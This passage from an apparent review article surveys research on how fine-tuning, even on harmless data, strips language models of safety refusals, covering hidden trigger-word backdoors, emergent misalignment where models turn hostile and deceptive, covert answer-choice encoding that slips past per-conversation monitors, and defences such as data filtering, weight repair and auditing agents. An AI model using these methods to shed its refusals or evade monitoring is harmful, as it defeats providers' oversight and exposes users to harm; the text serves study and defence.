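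*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this selection method with random choice by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 Dolly examples at a time. Random examples raised the share of harmful answers to Qi and colleagues' requests from 5.9 to 9.7 per cent, while the 1,000 that the gradient method ranked highest raised it to 79.3 per cent. On Alpaca the difference was smaller, 24.5 per cent against 9.7 for random examples. Training on the 1,000 Dolly examples ranked most suspicious by Llama Guard, Meta's filter for unsafe text, raised the rate to 71.4 per cent. Some of the damage from "harmless" datasets may therefore come from examples that a content filter would already rank as suspicious.

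Hsiung and colleagues suspected that resemblance to harmful data only partly explained the damage to safety training. They sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by the model's internal activity, without using harmful examples as reference points, and drew 100 examples at random from a group of list-style questions. By their measure, fine-tuning on these did about 16 per cent more damage than fine-tuning on the 100 examples chosen by He and colleagues' method. They propose that a set of near-identical examples leads the model to overfit, and that it loses refusal along with other behaviour.

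Their main experiment varied the safety data instead. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own models from the pretrained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained these to follow instructions, mixing in 0, 1,000, 5,000 or all of about 7,700 safety examples. For the sets of 1,000 and 5,000, they chose the safety examples most similar to the data of a later task, the least similar, or a random sample. They then fine-tuned every model on the later task's data, which was either Alpaca or SAMSum, a collection of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

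After harmless fine-tuning, the models whose safety data least resembled the task gave fewer harmful answers than those whose safety data most resembled it. This held in all eight comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two tasks and two amounts of safety data. The gaps ranged from 3 points to 10.3 points (70.0 against 80.3 per cent). Most are no wider than the spread Fraser and colleagues saw between random seeds, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure. But in three of the eight cases the random safety set did worse than the most similar one, and when the later data were harmful, one 7-billion-parameter model with dissimilar safety data did slightly worse than its counterpart.

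Hsiung and colleagues conclude that developers should keep their safety data confidential, because anyone who has the data can build a fine-tuning task that resembles it. Confidentiality would make a training record harder to check, since outsiders could not inspect the examples it describes.

The amount of safety data the model had mattered more than the kind. The table gives the share of harmful answers from the 7-billion-parameter models at the two extremes.

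| Later fine-tuning data | No safety examples | About 7,700 safety examples | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 3.3% | 60.0 |
| SAMSum summaries | 55.7% | 29.7% | 26.0 |
| Alpaca | 55.3% | 32.3% | 23.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 64.0% | 11.3 |
| 100 list-style harmless examples | 79.0% | 69.7% | 9.3 |

About two-fifths of the benefit of safety training remained after fine-tuning on ordinary task data, and under a fifth after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The list-style examples did as much damage as the harmful ones, although a reader would find nothing objectionable in them. These models had much less safety training than commercial products do, so the fractions may not apply to those products.

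The same experiment provides the strongest evidence that adding safety examples helps. When safety examples made up 3 per cent of Hsiung and colleagues' SAMSum data, the share of harmful answers from the model with full safety training fell from 29.7 to 2.7 per cent. On Alpaca it fell only from 32.3 to 21.7 per cent, much like Qi and colleagues' result on the same dataset. A stronger method trains the model to associate a secret phrase with safe behaviour, and the operator then adds the phrase to every conversation. This reduced the rate to 3.7 per cent after Alpaca and 2.0 per cent after SAMSum, with almost no loss in summary quality. The method protects users only if the operator adds the phrase.

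### Answering harmless questions that the model used to refuse

Fraser and colleagues' control suggests that the gap between the training answers and the model's own answers causes the damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) narrows this down to one kind of gap, where the training data pair a harmless question that the model refuses with an ordinary helpful answer. Training on these pairs teaches the model to replace refusals with answers, as harmful fine-tuning does with harmful questions. Wang and colleagues asked when the change learned on harmless questions spreads to harmful ones.

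Wang and colleagues began by inserting words that tend to trigger refusals into harmless Alpaca questions, leaving the answers unchanged. They varied the number and position of the words and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version. With four words scattered through each question, the original model refused 91 per cent of the training questions. After training, it answered 69 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench without a stock refusal phrase. With the same four words in a block at the end, the original model refused 94 per cent of the questions, but the trained model answered only 5 per cent of the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can learn to ignore odd words that always appear in the same place, so it doesn't need to become less inclined to refuse in general. A single word whose position varied offered no such shortcut, but the original model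 refused only 33 per cent of those questions, and the trained model answered 11 per cent of the harmful requests.

On this account, the spread occurs only if the training overturns many refusals and no superficial feature lets the model tell the training questions apart from other questions. The grid of results fits this account, but each cell comes from one training run and relies on phrase matching.

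A second test varied only the strength of the first condition. Wang and colleagues took 100 harmless questions and reworded each at four levels, so that the original model refused 6, 18, 49 or 88 per cent of them. The answers, the number of examples and the amount of training stayed the same. A language model then rated the harmfulness of replies to AdvBench from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.01 before this training, 1.00 after training on the original wording, and 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 after training at the four levels. This is the cleanest evidence for their explanation, because only the wording of the questions changed, but it too used only one seed.

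The larger comparison used questions that the original Llama-3.1 model refused 34 per cent of the time. The table gives the average harmfulness rating on AdvBench after 300 training steps.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' method | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Obedience examples of the kind Qi and colleagues used | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
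| Harmless questions reworded to draw refusals | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The reworded questions did more damage than any other harmless data, though much less than harmful examples. Llama Guard flagged none of the reworded questions. The rest of the table is evidence against the alarm of 2023. Ordinary Alpaca data barely changed these newer models, and the obedience examples that had undone Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals had little effect.

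The damage also depended on the share of reworded questions in the training data. With the total fixed at 1,000 examples, most of the damage came only once that share passed 70 per cent. Few ordinary datasets would look like that. The closest everyday case is a customer who trains a model to stop refusing legitimate questions, for instance about medicines or network security. Wang and colleagues also built a dataset that they label over-cautious, which weakened safety less than the reworded questions did. The model trained on the reworded set refused 3.5 per cent of 200 ordinary questions, against 3.0 per cent before fine-tuning, so a check on everyday use would have shown nothing unusual.

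### Emergent misalignment

All these studies measure whether a model complies with a harmful request. Emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025, is a different failure, in which training on bad behaviour in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. According to Gulati and Raval's *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), models trained only to write insecure code went on to express hostility to humans, give malicious advice about everyday life and act deceptively. These models gave harmful answers to innocent questions without any jailbreak, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals does so in response to harmful requests. Gulati and Raval produced the effect in Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that reads text and images, by training it on about 1,500 racially stereotyped answers to questions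 about photographs of faces. On 250 unrelated questions about images, a judge's misalignment score, which runs from 0 to 100, rose from 1.4 to 70.7. On text-only questions it reached 41.2. They counted the worst of three answers to each question, which raises the scores. The training data in both cases were harmful, but emergent misalignment matters here because a test made up of harmful requests would miss it.

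### A check on audio models

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested whether the effect extends to models that take speech as input. They fine-tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers, then played them the AdvBench requests as synthetic speech. For each model, they compared training on a random quarter of the data with training on the quarter closest to harmful speech in the model's own internal representation.

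| Model | Harmful answers before | After a random quarter | After the closest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 30.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 14.8% |

Similarity to harmful material strongly predicted damage in Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, as He and colleagues' work would suggest, but it made almost no difference in Audio Flamingo 3. The kind of similarity that mattered also varied by model. Choosing examples by the meaning of the words raised Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers to 87.1 per cent, while the sound of the recording mattered more for Qwen2.5-Omni. For Audio Flamingo 3, choosing examples by sound reduced harmful answers below the starting level.

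The effect was smaller on the paper's second set of harmful requests, where the Kimi-Audio copy that reached 87.1 per cent on AdvBench rose from 14.2 to 26.3 per cent. Training on a random half of the dataset left Kimi-Audio slightly safer on AdvBench, while training on three-quarters of it raised the rate to 32.7 per cent. The audio results support the claim that harmless data can weaken refusal in a model of another type, but they are evidence against relying on any single measure of similarity as a warning. Roh and colleagues also report two remedies that brought the rate close to zero: training on the examples farthest from harmful speech, and adding a safety instruction to the system prompt.

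### Filtering the data before training

If some harmless examples do most of the damage, a trainer can remove them first. Zhang and colleagues' method, DataShield, scores each example by how far it would move the model towards compliance. They record the model's internal activity while it processes compliant answers to harmful requests, do the same for refusals, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction v. For a training question with target answer y′, where the model's own answer would be y, the score is

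score = ( h(y′) − h(y) ) · v

where h is the average internal activity over an answer. An example whose target matches the model's own answer scores zero, which agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model trained on its own answers loses little.

Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of two datasets, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores and trained three models on the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tests.

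| Training data | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | Qi and colleagues' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Alpaca | 61.8% | 47.5% | 34.5% |
| Alpaca, filtered | 32.5% | 14.5% | 10.3% |
| Dolly | 80.5% | 80.0% | 59.7% |
| Dolly, filtered | 47.0% | 37.5% | 17.9% |

Filtering prevented between about half and nine-tenths of the rise, depending on the dataset and test. The smaller quantity of data does not explain this, because a rival method that also removed a fifth of the Alpaca examples reduced the DirectHarm4 figure only to 58.3 per cent. Even after filtering, the model trained on Dolly gave harmful answers to nearly half of the DirectHarm4 requests. The paper's figures for the other two models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, need some caution, because two rows of the Dolly results for Llama 3 also appear, identical to the last decimal, among those for Qwen2.5, which suggests a copying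 error.

These rates seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that ordinary Alpaca data did almost no damage to the same Llama model's safety. One likely reason is the amount of training. Their runs lasted 300 steps, whereas three passes over 10,000 examples in batches of 16 take 1,875. When Zhang and colleagues trained on only 1,000 random Alpaca examples, harmful answers reached 26.3 per cent on DirectHarm4 but fell from 7.9 to 5.2 per cent on Qi and colleagues' requests. A small run on harmless data may therefore have little effect on a recent model that a given test can detect, even if a longer run on the same kind of data may have a large one.

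Selecting the training examples can also reduce harmful answers. After training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.8 per cent of the DirectHarm4 requests, down from 11.0 per cent before. Part of that fall could come from the model refusing more harmless requests too.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, score the examples by their effect on the weights instead. They compute how one training step on an example would change the weights, then compare the direction of that change with the directions that lead to a deliberately harmful and a deliberately safe version of the model. Both this method and DataShield need access to the model's internals and a reference set of harmful requests, refusals and compliant answers. A provider of hosted fine-tuning has all of these. Someone who downloads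 open weights could assemble them too, but would have to know that a harmless-looking dataset carries the risk and want to avoid it.

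## Fine-tuning through a provider's service

Besides filtering the data, a provider of hosted fine-tuning can change the training procedure, repair and test the fine-tuned model, and read the customer's conversations with it. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that work during or after fine-tuning depend on this central control, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

### Screening the uploaded data

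Providers automatically check uploaded datasets before training starts. OpenAI's service rejects a dataset when too many of its examples violate the company's usage policies, according to *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. The training job fails if the harmful content exceeds a set severity. These categories don't include fraud or malware.

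In 2023 such checks missed even openly harmful data. Qi and colleagues ran three public moderation tools on the 100 harmful examples they had used for training. OpenAI's tool flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers, Perspective flagged 4 requests and 17 answers, and Detoxify flagged 6 requests and 27 answers. The screening built into OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of the examples. Yet GPT-4, using the usage policy and a rating scale, gave all 100 the worst score, so a much better filter was already possible.

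Qi and colleagues' other dataset had ten examples that trained the model to be obedient and contained no openly harmful text, so a better filter would not have caught it. None of the moderation tools flagged any of the examples, and neither did GPT-4. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3 per cent for a short run and 87.3 per cent for the longest. Capping the length of training would not be enough for every model, since the same short run raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate to 54.2 per cent. A minimum dataset size does not help much either, because OpenAI's minimum is ten examples, the number Qi and colleagues used.

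Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, got a similar result with OpenAI's most capable model of the time. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the preference stage of post-training. By fine-tuning GPT-4 through the service on 340 prompt-response pairs, they removed its protections with a success rate of up to 95 per cent. Although a weaker model had helped to produce the training data, the fine-tuned GPT-4 nearly matched the original on standard tests of ability and beat it on some. The customer therefore got a model with roughly GPT-4's abilities but without its refusals.

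### Changing how the model trains

The provider runs the training, so it can add safety examples to every customer's data without asking. When Qi and colleagues added three pairs of harmful requests and refusals to their ten obedience examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 87.3 to 43.3 per cent. Adding ten pairs lowered it to 13.0 per cent, still above the original model's 0. They expected this gap because the original had been trained by a more refined process than supervised training on a few refusals.

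A provider can also limit how far training moves the weights. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the loss:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ₀ is the safety-trained weights, ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance from them, and the constant λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less free to learn the customer's task. The method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017 against catastrophic forgetting refines this by penalising movement most in the weights that mattered most for the old task. Qi and colleagues suggest such methods but did not test them. A plain limit on distance may not stop an attack that needs only five training steps, because a limit loose enough for an honest customer's much longer run may also be loose enough for the attack.

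Other researchers change the fine-tuning procedure itself. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, list several such methods, including one from 2024 that optimises for safety and for the task separately so that the model drifts less. They object that most of these methods need extra computation, a modified training procedure or safety data for the customer's field, which often doesn't exist.

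### Repairing the model after training

Chhabra and colleagues' own method, SPECTRA, edits the finished model's weights without further training. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that deleting this direction from the weights stops the model refusing. SPECTRA builds on this finding by putting the direction back.

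Chhabra and colleagues first find the direction in the original, safety-trained model. As in DataShield, they subtract one average of internal activity from another, here over harmful and harmless prompts:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This gives a candidate for every layer of the model and several positions in the prompt. They keep the candidate that works best both when removed, which makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, and when added, which makes it refuse harmless ones.

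They then run the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and record the output of a weight matrix W. A standard decomposition picks out the few directions that carry most of this output, and Π denotes the operation that keeps only the part of an output lying along them. The repaired matrix is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where α sets the strength of the repair. Suppose that the old matrix turned an input x into the output h = Wx. The new one produces

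h′ = h + α (rᵀ Π h) r

The term in brackets is a single number that measures how much of the output lies along both the harmful-prompt directions and the refusal direction. It should be large for a harmful request, pushing the output towards refusal, and close to zero for a harmless one.

The method was tested on five specialised models that other people had trained and published, three based on Llama-2-7b-chat and two on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair. GCG is an automated search that uses the model's weights to find text that defeats its refusals. In TAP, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

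| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | GCG | TAP | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

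Four of the five models refused almost every plain request even before the repair. Only the Gemma finance model had clearly lost ordinary refusals, and it complied with 21 of 100 requests before the repair and none after. The repair mostly made the other models more resistant to jailbreaks, but unevenly. GCG still succeeded against the Llama law and finance models more than 40 per cent of the time. The comparison is between each fine-tuned model and its repaired version, so it doesn't show how close the repaired models came to the originals.

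The edit compensates for the damage without undoing it. In the medical Llama model, Chhabra and colleagues found that the signal along the refusal direction had dropped by roughly a quarter at the layer they edited. Almost all of the drop arose in earlier layers, which the edit does not change.

The repair had small side effects. The share of 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions that the models refused rose by 0.2 percentage points on average and 1.3 points in the worst case. The average rise for five rival methods ranged from 7.5 to 94.0 points. The largest fall on any general test was 5 points, for the Gemma finance model on yes-or-no questions. Chhabra and colleagues had to choose the strength of the repair separately for each model, which a provider with thousands of customers would need to automate. They expect that a sufficiently adaptive attacker could get round the repair. All five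 models came from ordinary specialist training, so the results are evidence about accidental damage and provide little evidence about customers who set out to remove refusals.

### Testing the finished model

A provider can refuse to serve a fine-tuned copy that fails a safety test. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the finished model to check for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the uploads. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable.

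Neither company's document gives the thresholds, so an outsider who learns that a model passed cannot tell how much of its refusal behavior it has lost. The test can also change. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same settings and random seed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. This is one customer's account, but it illustrates why a pass means little without the date and version of the test. There is better evidence that the checks have some effect from Fraser and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o-mini did not become more harmful after training on data that weakened open models.

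The checks are much weaker against a customer who hides the behaviour. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of refusals and harmful examples, and the request in every harmful example ended with the same secret words. The fine-tuned model gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2 per cent of ordinary harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8 per cent. The rate was 63.3 per cent when the secret words followed the request, so the model would pass a test that did not include them.

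Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to find such behaviour by giving the tester more access. Their auditor, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run a set of harmful requests in whatever form the data suggest. In one case it worked out a cipher from three training examples, sent both models a harmful request in that cipher, and decoded the fine-tuned model's harmful reply. It ends each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

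Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. All thirteen models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight attacks had got past its existing defences. The table gives the share of attack audits in which the auditor caught the attack, for different limits on how many audits of harmless jobs it may wrongly flag.

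| Tools available to the auditor | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, both models, and harmful requests adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data clearly helps, and adapting the test to the data helps more. However, the headline detection rate of 56.2 per cent, in the last row, depends heavily on one audit. Each row has only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. Allowing none cuts the detection rate in the last row to 6.2 per cent, far below that of the auditor with fewer tools. Some false alarms may also be correct in a sense, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal and the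 auditor sometimes detected this.

Honest customers far outnumber dishonest ones, which makes false alarms expensive. Suppose that one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is an attack. At the headline rates, the share of flagged jobs that are attacks is

(0.001 × 0.562) / (0.001 × 0.562 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.05

About 19 of every 20 flagged jobs would be harmless. A provider could use such a score to choose which jobs to review more closely, but blocking customers on the score alone would be hard to defend.

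### Monitoring conversations one at a time

A provider that runs the model can check each request and answer. Even if fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, a filter may therefore stop its harmful answers before they reach the customer. Davies and colleagues note that mixing harmful examples into ordinary data, or choosing harmless data that weaken refusal, does not evade this monitoring. Both methods still lead to harmful answers that a filter can recognise.

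Their main argument concerns what they call pointwise checks, which judge one training example or one conversation at a time. It assumes that providers permit harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as requests to translate or classify it. OpenAI's published rules for its models allow this. It also assumes that a model has several equally ordinary ways to answer such requests, and that the same variations recur from one request to the next.

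If both hold, fine-tuning can teach the model to choose among ordinary answers according to information that it would refuse to state. A choice among k answers can carry up to log₂ k bits, so four ordinary phrasings can indicate one of four options. Each exchange on its own complies with the usage policies, and the original model could well have produced it. A filter that passes honest exchanges must also pass the covert ones, because they differ only in a pattern across many exchanges. A stricter filter doesn't help, since it would flag honest customers at about the same rate.

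Davies and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, with multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright infringement. Models fine-tuned with two versions of the attack answered between 98 and 100 per cent of held-out questions correctly. The researchers added two monitors of their own, one for policy violations and one for anything suspicious, and counted every blocked answer as a failure, but the scores were still between 82 and 100 per cent. Under the same monitors, the scores of two older attacks that disguise text with a code fell to between 16 and 34 per cent. Removing all harmful text from the training data lowered the new attacks' scores only to between 69 and 97 per cent.

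The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions. Davies and colleagues describe an extension to free text but did not test it, and they say that other attacks are more practical. The attacker also had similar questions with known answers to train on. An attacker would have to extract detailed instructions in very small pieces, so the finding matters more for showing a limit on what pointwise checks can guarantee than for revealing a likely route to serious harm.

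The argument no longer applies if a provider drops the first assumption and refuses every request that contains harmful text, but this would turn away customers who moderate forums or translate evidence. The provider could also compare many exchanges at once, which the argument does not cover. Davies and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could learn up to nine different phrasings for each option with little loss of accuracy, which would make the pattern harder, but not impossible, to find. The argument also does not rule out detection by an auditor that reads a whole dataset. Egler and colleagues' eight attacks did not include this one, so it is unclear whether their auditor would catch it.

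### What providers offer in 2026

OpenAI is closing the service on which researchers ran most of these experiments. According to its *Deprecations* list, organisations that had never used fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have also been unable to create new jobs. The remaining customers can create them until 6 January 2027. For training on example answers, they can choose among three versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, whereas OpenAI mostly recommends models from the GPT-5.6 family to replace its retired ones.

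Other companies still offer fine-tuning. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could train o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from more than 13 regions. The service uses reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way of scoring answers instead of the answers themselves. This leaves less to inspect when checking the upload for harmful answers, so safety depends more on the test of the finished model. Microsoft's description of its safety tests lists GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but not o4-mini.

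There is less evidence about Google and Anthropic. Tessl (2026), a software vendor, reported on its blog that business customers can still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. The post gives little evidence of which versions they can fine-tune or what Google and Anthropic test afterwards. Davies and colleagues cite an Amazon guide from July 2024 in which the Claude model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from that year.

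After OpenAI ends new training, the models that customers have already fine-tuned will stay in service until OpenAI withdraws the underlying model. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, that will happen on 23 October 2026. OpenAI has not yet set a date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so customers may go on using fine-tuned copies of them well after January 2027, under whatever monitoring OpenAI keeps in place.

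## Why a few examples are enough

In the ten-example run, Llama-2-7b-Chat lost much of its refusal behaviour in five training steps but kept its ordinary abilities. Damage spread evenly over its 7 billion weights would not have been so selective. Researchers have tried to explain the result by measuring models before, during and after fine-tuning, and by working out mathematically what further training should do to a behaviour learned late and from little data. The measurements are more reliable than the mathematical arguments.

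### The opening words of an answer

In a follow-up to the ten-example experiments, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues studied where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They compared the pretrained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with the safety-trained versions the companies released. They call safety training shallow when it mainly changes the model's choice of the first few tokens.

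Before each token that it writes, a language model gives every candidate v a probability, which depends on the request and on the answer so far. Write P for these probabilities in the safety-trained model and Q for those in the pretrained, or base, model. The per-token divergence at position k is

Dₖ = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over all candidates. Dₖ, a case of what statisticians call KL divergence, is zero where the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

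This example uses a harmful request and a page-long compliant answer that opens with "Here are the steps". Both models are given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and the divergence compares their predictions for the next token. The figures below are invented and calculated with natural logarithms, assuming that each model can only continue the answer or switch to a refusal.

| Position in the answer | Base model carries on | Safety-trained model carries on | Divergence |
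|---|---|---|---|
| 1st token | 95% | 5% | 2.65 |
| 5th token | 98% | 80% | 0.30 |
| 50th token | 99% | 98% | 0.004 |

The two models differ sharply over how to begin. Once a compliant answer is under way, they continue it in almost the same manner.

Qi, Panda and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They generated a harmful answer to each of the 330 test requests from the earlier experiments, using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of these answers than over the rest.

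Another test shows how much a reply depends on its opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 per cent of the 330 requests, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7 per cent. When the base models, which had no safety training, were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", their rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. Pretraining had already taught these models how a text that opens with an apology usually continues, so safety training only had to teach them to open with one. When a reply already contained the first few words of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50 per cent.

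Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In the preference stage, the reward model scores only answers that the language model produces. Once the language model reliably opens with a refusal, it never writes the harmful middle of an answer, so the reward model cannot penalize it.

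This makes the speed of the attack less surprising. Training on a compliant answer pushes up the score that the model gives each target token, and the push is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. In the invented example the push is 0.95 at the first token and 0.02 at the fiftieth, so an early training step acts almost entirely on the opening words, where the refusal is. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss, the gradients and the change in the model's output were all largest at the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two steps, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six.

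The same arithmetic fits two results on harmless data. Training on a harmless question that the model would answer anyway changes the opening of its answers very little, because the model already expects those words. This agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers did little damage. It also agrees with *Safety Offset Learning*, which found that the most damaging harmless questions were ones the model had been refusing. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that shallow training probably also causes the harm from benign fine-tuning, but their token-by-token measurements of the attack used harmful examples.

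If the explanation is right, safety training should be harder to undo when it reaches further into an answer, or when the trainer keeps the opening tokens of refusals from changing much. Qi, Panda and colleagues report some gains from both kinds of safeguard. Shallowness comes from how developers train language models, not from a limit of the models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. For models that reason before they reply, the measurement on Llama 2 and Gemma is therefore a poor guide to where they decide to refuse.

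### A small share of the weights and a few directions

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues searched for the weights that refusal depends on. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), disabling a particular 3 per cent of the weights made the model's safety collapse, while disabling a random 3 per cent had almost no effect.

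In a model with 7 billion weights, 3 per cent is still 210 million. The result shows that refusal is concentrated in a small share of the weights, which helps explain how a model can lose its refusals and keep its other abilities. It doesn't show that fine-tuning works by changing those weights, since fine-tuning usually changes all the weights a little.

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern across that list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal depends largely on one such direction, a finding the SPECTRA repair relies on. In tests on chat models, removing this direction largely ended refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

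Later work found more structure. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 paper by Wollschläger and colleagues in which refusal depended on a cone of directions. With k basic directions b₁ to bₖ, the cone contains every combination

α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αₖbₖ, where no α is negative

With two directions, any direction in the wedge between them can control refusal. Russinovich (2026) reviews such analyses in *Fool's Gold* and likewise concludes that refusal in newer models occupies several dimensions.

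*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and for unclear questions. Each kind had its own direction, and those for safety and content policy lay closer to one another than to the rest. But pushing the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the kinds share, with other features shaping the style of each. Refusal is therefore more than a single direction, though it still takes up a very small part of the model's activation space. This fits the results in *TamperBench*, where fine-tuning with LoRA, which can change each weight matrix in only a few directions, undid refusals almost as well as changing all the weights.

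Models also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *Minionese* credits Zhao and colleagues (2025) with finding separate directions for the two, and with showing that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Zhang and colleagues tested for the same separation after benign fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in the analysis that led to their filter for training data. They computed a harmfulness direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and found that in the middle layers it was nearly perpendicular to the compliance direction.

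Fine-tuning moved the model's activity on harmful requests far along the compliance direction and hardly at all along the harmfulness direction. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the activity, harmful and harmless requests were still clearly separate. The fine-tuned model apparently still distinguished the two kinds of request, but the distinction less often led to a refusal. Weakening a link between two things the model has learned should take less training than erasing one of them. But the evidence comes from one model, and the model may not use the separation that researchers can see in its activity.

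### How fine-tuning moves the refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, followed these directions while training was under way. They first found the refusal cone of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then tracked four quantities on harmful requests:

- **Alignment** is the cosine between the model's activity and the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the original refusal directions.
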